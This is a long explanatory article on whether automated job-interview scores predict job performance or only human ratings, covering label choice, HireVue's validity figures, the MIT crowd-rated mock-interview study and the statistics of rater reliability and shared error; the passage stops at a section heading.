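# Automated job-interview scores: do they predict good hires or only human ratings?

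## What is an automated interview score, and what would make it valid?

An automated interview score is a number that software gives to a job interview, or to one answer in it. The interview is usually an asynchronous video interview, in which the candidate records answers to on-screen questions with no interviewer present. The software often rates one quality at a time, such as communication, adaptability or problem solving, and the employer uses the ratings to decide which candidates to consider further. In newer products, a conversational program asks the questions by voice, video or chat and follows up on the answers.

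Employers buy these tools mainly because they have more applicants than recruiters can talk to. *The Rise of the AI Interviewers*, a July 2026 feature from SHRM, the American professional body for personnel staff, reports the strongest take-up in frontline, campus and early-career hiring. Estimates of overall use vary widely. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, polled 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries and found that 52% of employers already used structured AI interviews, or 73% including those who plan to start within a year, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026). Another 2026 survey, covered in CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, put the use of automated pre-screening interviews at 23%. *Resourcing and talent planning report 2026* (2026), from the British professional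 body CIPD, describes the adoption of many recruitment technologies as "fairly limited". The lower figures are probably closer to the ordinary employer, though the questions differ too much to be sure. Some AI interviews also produce no score, only a summary of what the candidate said.

### From recording to number

Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021) built a scoring tool and described it in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, including parts that vendors mostly keep private. A speech-to-text program first produces a transcript. Other programs then convert the transcript, sound and picture into a long list of numbers called features. The verbal features include the length of the answer, the share of words longer than six letters, the use of 70 themed word lists, and counts of single words and two-word phrases. The vocal features include pitch, loudness and the rhythm of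 speech and silence. The facial features include head position and the strength of 19 small muscle movements.

A model then has to connect the features to a score, and for that it needs labels: values that people have already attached to some of the interviews, and that the model has to reproduce. Engineers also call them ground truth, which can mislead, because here the "truth" is usually somebody's opinion of a video. The simplest model is a weighted sum,

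score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

where each x is a feature and a fitting procedure picks the weights b that bring the scores as close as possible to the labels. The procedure contains no theory of good work. If the raters liked long answers, word count gets a positive weight. And because a model with thousands of features can match a few hundred labels by luck, researchers hold back some of the interviews and check the scores only on those.

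The validity of an automated interview score depends greatly on the label the model is trained to predict. Hickman and colleagues trained some models on personality ratings by observers who had watched the interview videos, and others on the interviewees' descriptions of themselves. The models trained on observers' ratings had stronger evidence of validity than those trained on self-descriptions, which had little. This makes sense because observers and models both rely only on the recorded behaviour.

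Many commercial tools now use words only. HireVue, whose platform has hosted more than 40 million video interviews, dropped facial analysis in 2020, saying it "no longer significantly added value to the assessments", as SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* reported. SHRM's *Employers Fear Using AI Candidate Assessments* describes another tool, Talent Select AI, which scores the words in interview transcripts. HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* describes its current method. A transcription system converts speech to text, with under 10% of words wrong on average in American English. A language model adapted from Facebook's RoBERTa then turns the text into 768 numbers that reflect the meaning of words in context, and a regression converts those numbers into a score for one of 19 competencies. When fitting the regression, HireVue also penalises gaps between demographic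 groups, so the weights balance matching the labels against narrowing the gaps.

HireVue trained about 60 people to produce its labels. Two or three of them rated each answer on a five-level scale, from novice to expert, with typical behaviour described for each level. They met regularly to align their ratings, and HireVue re-scored or removed answers on which they differed widely. Removing these answers makes the labels cleaner, but it probably also makes agreement look somewhat better than it would be for live applicants, whose answers would include such cases.

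In another design, the developer skips the fitting and instead gives a general-purpose language model the transcript and a written rating guide, and asks for a rating. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) does this for a selection format that consists of several short interviews, using one program to prepare the transcript and a separate one for each criterion. It reports reliability on par with human experts. The scores are still checked against human ratings, and here the comparison is slightly mismatched because the experts had watched the full video, while the language model had only the text.

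### Four things to compare a score with

Whatever the software's design, somebody has to check its score against an outside measure. The four available measures are listed here in order from the recording to the workplace. Crowd ratings come from paid online workers who are not recruiters, such as the Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who rated mock interviews (practice interviews with no job at stake) that researchers recorded at MIT. Trained-rater ratings come from people who have learned a common scale and practised on example answers, such as HireVue's 60 raters. A hiring decision is what an employer did with a real applicant: reject, advance, offer or hire. Job performance is how well the person then does the work, measured by supervisor or customer ratings, output, or whether they stay.

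These can differ for the same person. Ruth, an invented candidate, applies to an insurer to handle claims. When asked about a time she solved a problem with little information, she describes warmly and fluently how her old team untangled a billing error. Ten online workers watch the video and give her an average of 6 out of 7. Two trained raters give her 2 out of 5 for problem solving, because their guide asks what the candidate did and Ruth described only what the team did. The insurer hires her because it has twelve vacancies to fill by the end of the month and she has handled claims before. A year later, her supervisor ranks her in the middle of the team because her work is accurate but slow, while her customers rate her near the top.

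Ruth would get a high score from a model that perfectly reproduced the crowd's ratings and a low score from one that perfectly reproduced the trained raters' ratings. Both vendors could truthfully advertise their tools as accurate. The insurer would not have learned about the slow files or the contented customers from either result.

The evidence also gets scarcer and more expensive to collect as it moves from crowd ratings to job performance. Researchers can buy crowd ratings for a set of videos in an afternoon. Training raters takes weeks, and hiring decisions exist only where people applied for real jobs. Job performance takes months to observe, and employers observe it only for the people they hire, so if the insurer had rejected Ruth, nobody would have found out how she handled claims.

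### Correlation, reliability and two kinds of validity

Researchers usually express agreement between a score and any of these four as a correlation, written r. They convert each person's score into the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average, do the same for the rating or outcome, multiply the two numbers for each person, and average the products. The result is 1 when the two rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 when they have no straight-line relation, and −1 when one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises. If both follow a bell curve, a person in the top half on one has a chance of ½ + arcsin(r)/π of being in the top half on the other. That chance is 50% when r is 0, 58% when r is 0.25, 67% when r is 0.5 and 75% when r is 0.7.

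Reliability is how consistently a measurement repeats, on a scale from 0 to 1. It can be measured across raters (do two people give the same answer the same mark?) or across occasions (does the same candidate get a similar score next month?). HireVue describes its models as "completely consistent across candidate pools", which is true in the sense that the same algorithm treats every transcript alike. This is easy to confuse with reliability across occasions, but it is much weaker, because a candidate doesn't supply the same transcript twice. Hickman and colleagues point out that people practise between interviews, their nerves and mood change, and they tell a different story. When the researchers had 99 people repeat an interview, the evidence on reliability was mixed. A score that mostly reflects which story a candidate happened to think of that day cannot predict much about their job performance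 over the next year.

Convergent validity is the correlation between a score and another measure of the same quality, such as the software's mark for teamwork and a trained rater's. Criterion-related validity is the correlation between a score and an outcome that matters to the employer. SHRM, in its advice on checking hiring tools, asks whether people who score higher tend to do the job better. A researcher can study this predictively, by scoring applicants and later checking how well the hires perform, or concurrently, by scoring current employees and comparing the scores with their present performance. A concurrent study is quicker, but current employees may answer interview questions differently from applicants.

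An automated score that agrees with trained raters does not necessarily predict job performance, even if the raters' own ratings do. Suppose the score correlates 0.69 with the ratings and the ratings correlate 0.40 with performance. The correlation between score and performance could then be anywhere from −0.39 to 0.94. If the score were related to performance only through what the raters noticed, the correlation would be the product of the two, about 0.28. The actual correlation is probably positive and modest, but that is a guess until somebody measures it.

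### One vendor's figures, sorted

HireVue publishes more than most vendors, and its figures measure different things. The one it now quotes most is an average correlation of 0.69 between its scores and those of its trained raters, across 99,411 evaluated responses. By the formula above, an answer in the software's top half has about a 74% chance of being in the raters' top half. The correlation is a good result for convergent validity, but it doesn't measure job performance.

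*HireVue's Assessment Science* (Leutner, Liff and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by the company's own staff, also reports "predictive validities" of 0.25 to 0.49 with job-related outcomes, based on six studies.

| Job | Outcome | Initial sample | r | What the score was compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight attendant | Hiring outcomes | 53,194 | 0.49 | Hiring decision |
| Technology sales representative | Sales | 380 | 0.42 | Job performance |
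| Tutor | Client ratings | 6,345 | 0.35 | Job performance |
| Driver | Safety behaviour | 710 | 0.34 | Job performance (concurrent study) |
| Retail sales associate | One-year retention | 696 | 0.29 | Job performance |
| Call-centre reservation sales | Sales | 404 | 0.25 | Job performance |

The highest figure, from a study with 86% of the people in the table, is a correlation with the airline's hiring decisions, not with how good the flight attendants were at their jobs. The other correlations do concern people's work, and they range from 0.25 to 0.42, which is still respectable for an interview.

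Leutner and colleagues explain that HireVue also builds custom assessments, whose models predict one customer's outcome directly. Their example is the 0.42 result for sales representatives, where the model was trained on sales records. The 0.42 is therefore not evidence for the standard competency scores, which HireVue fits to trained raters' marks, and the 0.69 is not evidence for the custom model.

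HireVue's *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* describes the company's technology as "continuously validated against real hiring outcomes" but gives no figures. "Hiring outcomes" could mean how the hires turned out or who got the job. It appears to mean who got the job in the 2021 table, which lists it separately from sales, safety and retention.

### Valid for what?

Validity belongs to a particular use of a score, meaning a particular set of questions, job, group of applicants and decision. In the table, one vendor's scores correlate with sales at 0.42 in one job and 0.25 in another. Hickman and colleagues note that some vendors let employers apply a model to answers to questions other than the ones it was fitted on. Employers would then need to test whether the earlier evidence still holds.

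Whether a score is valid depends as much on the decision it is used for as on the job. A score might do well at picking out applicants who barely answered the question but be useless for ranking five good finalists, and a single correlation over the whole pool would hide this. HireVue leaves thresholds and pass marks to the employer, according to its 2026 guide for corporate buyers, and the 2025 statement recommends showing recruiters a tier such as top, middle or bottom instead of the number. Two employers with the same software can therefore use it quite differently, and the evidence may support one use but not the other.

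Some uses of the scores need much less evidence than hiring does. A student rehearsing for interviews wants to know how a trained listener would rate an answer, so a correlation of 0.69 with trained raters is nearly all the evidence needed. An employer who wants the software to take over first-round marking from its own trained staff can also learn a good deal from that figure. But if Ruth's insurer wants better claims handlers, it needs to compare the scores with how well its claims handlers did the job.

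## How were crowd ratings turned into ground truth?

Crowd ratings are the cheapest of the four measures, and one early study, *Automated Analysis and Prediction of Job Interview Performance* (Naim, Tanveer and colleagues, 2015), documents almost every step in turning them into labels. Naim's team trained a model to reproduce nine Amazon Mechanical Turk workers' ratings of 138 mock interviews with MIT students. The recordings came from *MACH* (Hoque, Courgeon and colleagues, 2013), a project that built a virtual interviewer for people to practise with, and Naim's team planned to add its predictions to that coach. Neither team set out to screen applicants. But one of the ratings the model predicts is called "recommend hiring", so readers can easily mistake a result about crowd opinion for a result about jobs.

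### Five questions and no job

Two MIT career counsellors, each with over five years' experience, interviewed 90 third-year undergraduates, all native English speakers. They interviewed each student before and after an intervention meant to improve the student's interviewing. The researchers paid each student $50 and promised to send the résumés of the top 5% to Deloitte, IDEO and Intuit, which would consider them for summer internships. Afterwards 69 students (43 women and 26 men) agreed to let researchers use their videos, giving 138 interviews with an average length of 4.7 minutes.

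The counsellors asked the same five questions in the same order. Students were asked to talk about themselves, describe a time they showed leadership, describe a challenge they faced in a team and how they overcame it, name one of their weaknesses and how they planned to overcome it, and explain why they should be hired. The students received no job description, so the last question didn't refer to a particular job. Naim and colleagues left out the job on purpose because MIT had only about 700 native English speakers in that year group, and they expected to recruit far fewer than 90 of them for an interview about one specific job.

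The rating sheet had 16 questions, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Two covered how well the student performed overall and how likely the student was to be hired. The other 14 covered behaviour, such as engaging tone, excitement, eye contact, smiling, friendliness, speaking rate, filler words, pauses, calmness and awkwardness. Only one of these, on whether the answers were structured, relates closely to the substance of what a student said. Naim and colleagues wanted the questions to cover both warmth and competence, and gave speaking rate as their example of competence.

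Their paper opens with two invented students answering a question about leadership. John says, loudly and with a smile, that he led a team of ten by showing them how to program a robot, that they did a wonderful job and that it was fun. Matt hesitates, then says his group did almost nothing until the last moment, so he had to step in and make them work. He says the project succeeded, and looks away. The researchers say most people would find John more engaging. But a trained rater with a scoring guide for leadership could well put Matt ahead, because he describes rescuing a failing team. The 16-question sheet has no question about leadership.

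### Why the counsellors did not supply the labels

Naim and colleagues did not use the counsellors' ratings as labels, although the counsellors had filled in the same sheet. The counsellors had met each student twice and given feedback after each session, so their ratings might partly reflect how the student had taken the advice. Mechanical Turk workers had no previous contact with the students, and they could pause and replay the videos.

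*Automated Prediction and Analysis of Job Interview Performance* (Naim, Tanveer and colleagues, 2015), the conference version of the work, described the workers as "more objective". The longer preprint describes them as "less affected by bias", which is closer to the truth, though using workers removes only the bias that comes from having coached the interviewee. The researchers also concede that the workers' ratings probably resemble those of an audience more than those of experts.

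The researchers admitted only workers in the United States whose past tasks on the site had an approval rate above 95%. The final journal version (Naim, Tanveer and colleagues, 2018) adds this detail, which is not in the preprint of the same title. Twenty-five workers then rated five control videos, and the researchers kept the ten whose ratings agreed best with the counsellors'. One of the ten never finished, which left nine ratings for every interview.

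The counsellors' judgement therefore affects the label only through a five-video entrance test for the crowd workers. Someone who rated five videos at random would still correlate with the counsellors at 0.5 or better about one time in five, so about five of 25 such people would look quite good. The real workers were surely better than random, but five videos are too few to tell a good judge from a fairly good one.

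For both the overall rating and "recommend hiring", a worker's ratings across all the interviews had an average correlation of 0.49 with the mean of the other workers' ratings. Naim and colleagues also report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. It was 0.19 for the overall rating, 0.21 for hiring and 0.36 for engaging tone, the highest of the 16. Alpha is lower than the correlation partly because it also falls when raters rank people alike but use different parts of the scale.

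### Nine opinions, one number

The researchers combined the nine ratings using a weighted average rather than a simple one, so that better raters would count for more. They took the method from *Learning from Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010). It is difficult to identify the better raters when nobody has the right answers.

The method starts from an assumption. Each video i has a true rating tᵢ, and the rating rᵢⱼ that worker j gives it is the true rating plus random noise:

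rᵢⱼ = tᵢ + noise, where the noise follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1/λⱼ

A worker with a large λ has little noise, so λ serves as a measure of the worker's reliability. For any guess at the true ratings and the λs, the bell-curve formula gives the probability of the ratings that the workers actually gave. Its logarithm, leaving out a constant, is

L = Σᵢ Σⱼ [ ½ log λⱼ − ½ λⱼ (rᵢⱼ − tᵢ)² ]

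and the best guess is the one that makes L as large as possible. To find it, take the slope of L in each unknown and set it to zero. For the true rating of video i this gives

tᵢ = Σⱼ λⱼ rᵢⱼ / Σⱼ λⱼ

which is an average of the ratings weighted by reliability. For worker j, with N videos, the slope is N/(2λⱼ) − ½ Σᵢ (rᵢⱼ − tᵢ)², and setting it to zero gives

λⱼ = N / Σᵢ (rᵢⱼ − tᵢ)²

A worker's weight is the number of videos divided by the sum of the worker's squared deviations from the true ratings. The weights and the true ratings depend on each other, so the computer starts with a guess at the true ratings, such as the plain average, and then calculates the weights and the true ratings in turn until the numbers stop changing.

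The preprint and the journal version both print the last formula upside down, as the sum of squared deviations divided by N. Raykar and colleagues give it correctly. This is probably a misprint and not a flaw in the results, since the surrounding text correctly defines λ as the inverse of the variance. But anyone who programmed the method from the printed formula would give the most weight to the rater who deviates most from the others.

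A small invented example shows what the method does. Three raters watch four videos.

| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Plain average | Weighted average after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4.67 | 5.52 |
| Video 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.67 | 4.58 |
| Video 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4.00 | 3.36 |
| Video 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.12 |
| Sum of squared deviations from the plain average | 3.00 | 3.33 | 11.67 | | |
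| Weight (4 divided by that sum) | 1.33 | 1.20 | 0.34 | | |
| Share of the total weight | 46% | 42% | 12% | | |

Rater C started with a third of the weight and has 12% after one pass. A second pass cuts that to below 2%. (The misprinted formula would have given C 65% on the first pass.) With more passes, B's weight also gradually shrinks towards zero, because the weighted average is already slightly closer to A's rating of video 2 than to B's, and each pass widens the gap. With nine raters of similar quality, one rater doesn't normally end up with nearly all the weight, so the MIT labels probably did combine several raters' ratings.

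Suppose an employer hires all four people and the person in video 3 turns out to be the best of them, as only C expected. C's weight would stay the same, because it is calculated only from the ratings. A rater gains weight by agreeing with the others, whether or not the others are right about who will do the job well.

Agreement between raters usually does indicate accuracy, because two raters who were both guessing would seldom guess alike. Raykar and colleagues tested the method on medical images with eight simulated radiologists, one expert and seven novices. Its estimates of which growths were malignant reached an AUC of 0.967, against 0.872 for a majority vote. (AUC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.) The method could find the lone expert because the simulated novices made their mistakes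 independently, as it assumes.

People who watch interviews probably don't make their mistakes independently. If all nine workers favored people who talked fast and smiled, and those people were no better at work, the "true" rating would include that bias, and a tenth worker who ignored smiles would look unreliable. Raykar and colleagues could check for this kind of error because biopsies had shown which growths were cancer. Naim and colleagues had no such check. The closest equivalent would have been a record of how the students later did at work.

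The formula also has no term for how strict a worker is. A worker who ranked every student exactly as the others did, but scored everyone two points lower, would get a lower weight.

### How well the model matched the workers

The researchers then measured vocal, verbal and facial features of each interview, much like those in the first section. Mechanical Turk workers typed the transcripts and were told to keep every "uh" and "umm". The researchers fitted two versions of the weighted sum, support vector regression and Lasso. Both hold the weights down, which makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in a small dataset. They trained each model on 80% of the videos and tested it on the other 20%, then averaged the results over 1,000 random splits.

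With support vector regression, the predictions correlated at about 0.70 with the workers' weighted ratings for overall performance and for "recommend hiring". The correlations for excitement, engagement and friendliness were 0.75 or higher. When the researchers split the interviews at the median, the model distinguished the top half from the bottom half with an AUC of 0.805 for the overall rating and 0.815 for hiring.

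The hiring figure is based on the question "How likely is he to be hired?", which nine people who were not recruiters answered about a student who had not applied for any job. They were guessing what an unnamed employer might do, and the model predicted their guesses. Their answers also correlated above 0.9 with their ratings of overall performance, so "recommend hiring" measures more or less the same thing as the overall rating.

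Predictions were much worse for some behaviours, including stress, calmness and eye contact. Naim and colleagues say the labels for some of these were unreliable because the workers disagreed with one another. They add that the software did not track the students' eyes, so it had little information about eye contact.

### Every student appears twice

The preprint describes a random split of the videos into training and test sets, but the 138 videos show only 69 students, each interviewed twice. When a video falls into the test set, the same student's other interview has an 80% chance of being in the training set. A person's voice, vocabulary and smile change little between two interviews, and the impression they make probably changes little too. The model could therefore do well on a test video partly because it had learned that a similar voice got a 5.5. An employer would use the model only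 on people it was not trained on, so it would not have this advantage.

In the journal version, Naim and colleagues corrected this by splitting the data by student instead of by video, so that both interviews with a student landed on the same side of the split. The correlations fell to just above 0.62 for the overall rating and for hiring, and to 0.70 or more for excitement, engagement and friendliness. At a correlation of 0.62, an interview in the top half of the model's scores has a 71% chance of being in the top half of the workers' ratings, down from 75% before the correction.

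For a human comparison, they also picked one of the nine workers at random for each test video and used that worker's rating as the prediction.

| What the workers rated | AUC, videos divided at random (2015) | AUC, people divided (2018) | AUC, one worker picked at random (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | 0.805 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Recommend hiring | 0.815 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Excitement | 0.904 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
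| Engaging tone | 0.858 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Friendliness | 0.824 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Eye contact | 0.676 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Calmness | 0.651 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Lack of stress | 0.604 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

The drop is fairly small and uneven, so the original figures were somewhat too high but still had some value. The division of the data may not explain the whole drop, because the researchers also changed how they chose the word categories. The new procedure dropped one category at a time and kept whichever set gave the best accuracy in cross-validation. If it ran on all 69 students, data from the students in the test sets influenced the choice of categories, which would inflate the results slightly. The journal version's conclusion still repeats the older, higher figures, so anyone who quotes it will use the wrong ones.

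For most of the ratings, the model beat the single worker, even though the worker's own rating forms part of the label. Naim and colleagues attribute this to training the model on an average of nine people's ratings, which makes it less subject to any one person's quirks. That explanation seems right. The advantage is useful for predicting what a crowd will think of an interview, but it helps predict performance at work only to the extent that the crowd's opinion does.

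The sample is also small. Repeating the division 1,000 times averages out chance differences in who is in the test set, but it adds no new people. A rough calculation that treats the 69 students as the sample gives a range of about 0.45 to 0.75 for the true correlation for the overall rating.

### What raised a student's score

Because the researchers put all the features on the same scale, the size of a weight shows roughly how much a feature affects the prediction. For "recommend hiring" in the preprint, words per second had the largest weight (0.138), followed by the bandwidth of the first formant, an acoustic property of the voice (−0.134). Filler words lowered the score (−0.126), as did a larger share of silence and other unvoiced sound (−0.116), while smiling raised it (0.101).

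Words mattered more for the two general ratings than for excitement, engagement or friendliness, which depended more on the sound of the voice. But the word features were mostly counts, such as the number of different words and the share of quantifiers or prepositions, along with 20 topics that a program had found by grouping words that tend to occur together. These features couldn't measure whether a story about leadership actually demonstrated it. The researchers also noticed that a single swear word had ruined some interviews, and a model built on averages over the whole interview would mostly fail to detect that.

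The researchers used these weights and related correlations to advise candidates to speak more fluently, use fewer fillers and more unique words, smile more, and say "we" instead of "I". The evidence for the last item is thin. Neither pronoun is among the 20 features with the largest weights for overall performance or for hiring, and the support for "we" comes mainly from the friendliness ratings. The trained raters also gave Ruth, the invented claims handler from the first section, lower marks for saying "we".

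Other weights would be strange as advice. The researchers write that high ratings went with positive emotion words, but in their table those words have a negative weight for both general ratings, and in the journal version words of sadness have a positive weight for hiring. Positive emotion words can go with high ratings and still have a negative weight, because when features overlap, a weight reflects only what a feature adds beyond the others. With so few interviews, a weight's sign can also easily be due to chance.

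In a further experiment, a different set of five workers rated each answer separately, with the clips in shuffled order. Ratings of the first answer, to "tell me about yourself", correlated most strongly with ratings of the whole interview, and the correlation declined over the questions that followed. Naim and colleagues call this a sign that first impressions matter, but rightly note that they can't separate the effect of coming first from the effect of the question itself, because every student answered the same question first. The pattern still suggests that the labels largely reflect a general impression of the person.

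### What the researchers conceded

Naim and colleagues acknowledge most of the weaknesses. They write that the ratings may differ from the opinion of a hiring manager with a particular job to fill. Without a job description, they add, the ratings may not match real hiring decisions and may lean more towards non-verbal cues, because the raters had no specific skills to look for. A bias towards non-verbal cues is plausible, but these recordings can't be used to test it because none of the interviews had a job description.

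They doubted that the interviews were really stressful. A one-in-twenty chance of having a résumé passed on is a weaker incentive than a job offer, and a student with little to lose may talk more fluently than they would in front of an employer, or may try less hard. We can't tell from the data which happened.

The workers were not professionals, and the students were all third-years at one very selective university. The data used to fit the model included no one who left school at 16, had twenty years' experience or learned English as an adult. Speaking rate and filler words had some of the largest weights, and people who interview in a second language are likely to differ on both.

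The preprint ends with plans to collect ratings from a panel of experts, specify a job and offer stronger incentives. Three years later, the journal version still listed these as future work. The lab, ROC HCI, offers the dataset on request to people with an academic email address through its page *automated prediction of job interview performances*, so someone else could still add the expert ratings. Finding out how the 69 students did in their jobs would take much more work and require their consent.

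## How good can a label made of human ratings be?

When each student appeared in either the training data or the test data, but not both, the MIT model's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the nine workers' ratings. How good that is depends on the highest correlation the model could have reached, which is below 1 because the workers disagreed with one another.

### The ceiling

Suppose the average rating X of an interview has two parts. C is the shared opinion, meaning the average rating that an unlimited number of similar raters would give. E is noise, such as the effect of one rater's bad mood or inattention.

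X = C + E

The reliability of X, written ρ, is the share of its variation that comes from C, and the correlation between X and C works out as √ρ. Software that sees only the recording cannot know which rater was tired, so its score S can be related to X only through C:

corr(S, X) = corr(S, C) × √ρ

Since corr(S, C) is at most 1, the score's correlation with the ratings can't exceed √ρ. If the ratings' reliability is 0.66, this ceiling is 0.81. *Psychometric properties of automated video interview competency assessments* reports a widely quoted correlation of 0.66 between HireVue's scores and trained raters' ratings. Dividing that correlation by the ceiling gives about 0.81, an estimate of the score's correlation with the endless panel.

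Psychologists call this step correction for attenuation, and its result depends heavily on the ratings' reliability. The same 0.66 becomes 0.74 if that reliability is 0.80, and 0.93 if it is 0.50, so a vendor with less reliable raters gets a larger upward correction. The corrected figure also describes agreement with a perfectly reliable panel, which no employer has.

Adding raters raises the ceiling. If one rater's reliability is ρ₁, the average of k raters has reliability

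ρₖ = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁)

In the MIT study, each worker's ratings correlated 0.49 with the mean of the others, which implies a correlation of about 0.31 between two workers' ratings. The average of nine such workers' ratings has a reliability of about 0.80, which limits a model's expected correlation with it to about 0.89. The model reached 0.62, about 70% of that limit, so disagreement among the workers explains only a small part of its shortfall from a perfect correlation. The rest probably comes from the small sample and crude features.

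### When a score predicts better than its own labels

People often assume that a model can be no better than the ratings it learned from. That is true of its agreement with those ratings, but not of its correlation with something else, such as sales. Suppose the ratings and the score are both related to an outcome Y only through the shared opinion C. Dividing one correlation by the other then gives

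corr(S, Y) / corr(X, Y) = corr(S, X) / ρ

The score predicts the outcome better than the ratings do whenever its correlation with the ratings is higher than the ratings' reliability. If both are 0.66, the score and the ratings predict the outcome equally well. If the reliability were 0.50 and the correlation stayed at 0.66, the score would predict about a third better.

The gain comes from averaging. A tired rater marks one good answer down, but the same words and sounds occur in interviews that other raters marked fairly. Over several hundred interviews these random errors mostly cancel, and the fitted weights reflect what the raters had in common. With few interviews, much of the random error stays in the weights.

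Hickman, Liff and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of the Training Sample Size, Ground Truth Reliability, and NLP Method*, varied the amount of training data across several sets of interviews. Two of the four researchers work at HireVue. When interviewers' ratings were the labels, hundreds of interviews were enough for research, though the researchers recommend more for commercial tools that have to work across populations and over time. In a summary of the same work, *Machine Learning Research Requires Smaller Sample Sizes than Previously Thought*, they report that for most qualities neither validity nor reliability improved much beyond about 500 observations. Their findings on the reliability of the labels were mixed, perhaps because they controlled the sample size but could only observe the reliability, which differed along with the quality being rated and the kind of label.

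Hickman, Tay and Woo (2025), in *Are Automated Video Interviews Smart Enough?*, trained models on two samples of mock video interviews to predict general mental ability, verbal ability and "intellect", meaning how clever the interviewee seemed to observers who had never met them. The intellect models' scores correlated more strongly with other measures of ability and with outside criteria than did the observer ratings they were trained on.

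Averaging could produce that result, but the researchers also found that the intellect scores had limited discriminant validity, meaning they did not separate intellect well from other qualities. All three kinds of model picked up similar verbal behaviour, so the intellect model may have become a general measure of how well people talk, which may be what correlates with the criteria. To tell the two explanations apart, one would check whether the model's correlation with the observers exceeded the observers' reliability by enough to account for the gain. The difference might not matter to an employer unless the job needs cleverness more than fluency.

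In another study the score did worse than its labels. *Automatic scoring of speeded interpersonal assessment center exercises via machine learning* (Hickman, Herde and colleagues, 2023) used recordings of 96 MBA students who each did 18 three-minute role-plays, such as placating a police inspector angry about an event's safety plan. Assessors rated each role-play using checklists of effective behaviour. Seven months later, instructors rated the students' performance, teamwork and communication on the course.

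Within a single role-play, the assessors' average had a mean reliability of about 0.68, and the model's scores correlated 0.41 with it. By the rule above, the model should predict the instructors' ratings about 60% as well as the assessors did (0.41 / 0.68). The actual correlations averaged 0.19 for the model and 0.32 for the assessors, a ratio of 59%. The match is this close partly by luck, but the rule seems to fit well. With all 18 role-plays combined, the correlation with the instructors' ratings was 0.57 for the assessors, 0.53 for the role-playing assessor alone and 0.47 for the model. It was 0.55 for the role player and the model together, so the model could replace the other assessors with little loss in prediction.

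The model also agreed better with the assessors in the role-plays where the assessors agreed better with one another (a correlation of about 0.61 across the 18). But high reliability doesn't guarantee a good model. In one role-play, a colleague criticises the student and presses for quick decisions. The assessors' ratings of it had a reliability of 0.57 and predicted the instructors' ratings better than their ratings of any other role-play did, with a correlation of 0.47. The model's scores correlated only 0.06 with the assessors'. The model had only the transcript, and perhaps the assessors' ratings depended on how the students took the criticism.

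### Errors that raters share

The rule for beating labels counts everything the raters agree on as useful. But raters can agree on something irrelevant, such as a preference for good-looking candidates. So the shared opinion C itself has two parts, the quality that the employer wants and the error that all the raters make together:

one rater's rating = quality + shared error + private error

Averaging ratings from more people reduces only private error, which differs from rater to rater. Suppose that 30% of the variation in one rater's ratings comes from the quality being rated, 15% from shared error and 55% from private error.

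| Number of raters | Reliability of their average | Correlation of their average with the quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The average rating from fifty raters is almost perfectly reliable, but a third of the variation in what they agree on is still error. A model trained on that average will learn the error as readily as the quality being rated. The MIT team's weighting method can't separate the two either, because it also relies on agreement between raters.

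The best-known test for shared error in interview ratings used recordings from Chen, Zhao and colleagues' *Automated Video Interview Judgment on a Large-Sized Corpus Collected Online* (2017). The researchers paid 260 Mechanical Turk workers up to $10 each to answer eight questions about past behaviour at work, with a minute to prepare and two minutes to speak. Five raters from Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, then rated 1,891 answers and marked on a 7-point scale whether they would hire the person for an entry-level office job. The raters, whom the paper calls trained experts, had experience scoring essays and video performances, but they had no training for this task and no descriptions of what each point on the scale meant.

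The average of the five hiring ratings had an intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability, of 0.79. That puts the ceiling at 0.89 and implies that pairs of raters correlated at only about 0.43 on average. The researchers also report that each rater correlated 0.74 on average with the panel's mean. This doesn't indicate closer agreement, because the mean includes the rater's own marks, and five raters who correlate at 0.43 with one another would produce the same figure.

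They then split the answers at the median into "high" and "low" and trained models to tell the two groups apart. This split treats an answer just above the median the same as the best answer in the set. By the bell-curve formula from the first section, a second panel as good as the first would put about one in five answers in the opposite group. The models scored 0.66 from the words and 0.63 from the voice, on a measure where guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

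Leong, Roohr and colleagues (2019), in *To Trust, or Not to Trust?*, tested how well the same labels could be predicted from things that should not matter. Two more raters coded each interviewee's gender, race, age, weight, attractiveness, accent and any facial stigma, along with how much of the room was visible and what was on the wall. A model given only these codes scored up to 0.748, compared with 0.727 for a neural network that used features of the recordings and 0.675 for calling every answer "high". Combining the codes with the recording features raised the score to 0.765. In one case the researchers examined closely, the label "unattractive" added 14 percentage points to the probability of a low rating.

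Most of this effect may come from how the researchers divided the data. Leong's team split it answer by answer, so the same person could appear on both sides, whereas Chen's team had kept each person's answers together. The MIT team's first split had the same flaw as Leong's. Here all eight of a person's answers carry the same nine codes, and few other people share that combination, so the codes nearly identify the person. The results fit this explanation: the nearest-neighbour method, which looks up the most similar earlier cases, scored 0.713, while logistic regression, which can only add up the effect of each code, scored 0.572. Leong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the system on new people, which they leave to future work, and that they have not shown that looks caused the ratings. The study gives a reason to suspect shared error in these labels, but it does not measure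 it.

The role-play study also tested a model that used only the number of words the student spoke and the square of that number. Its overall scores correlated 0.77 with the assessors' overall ratings, the same as the researchers' preferred model, which used the words themselves. People who handle a conversation well may have more to say, or assessors may be impressed by people who talk a lot, and the correlation can't show which.

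### Bias that enters after the rating

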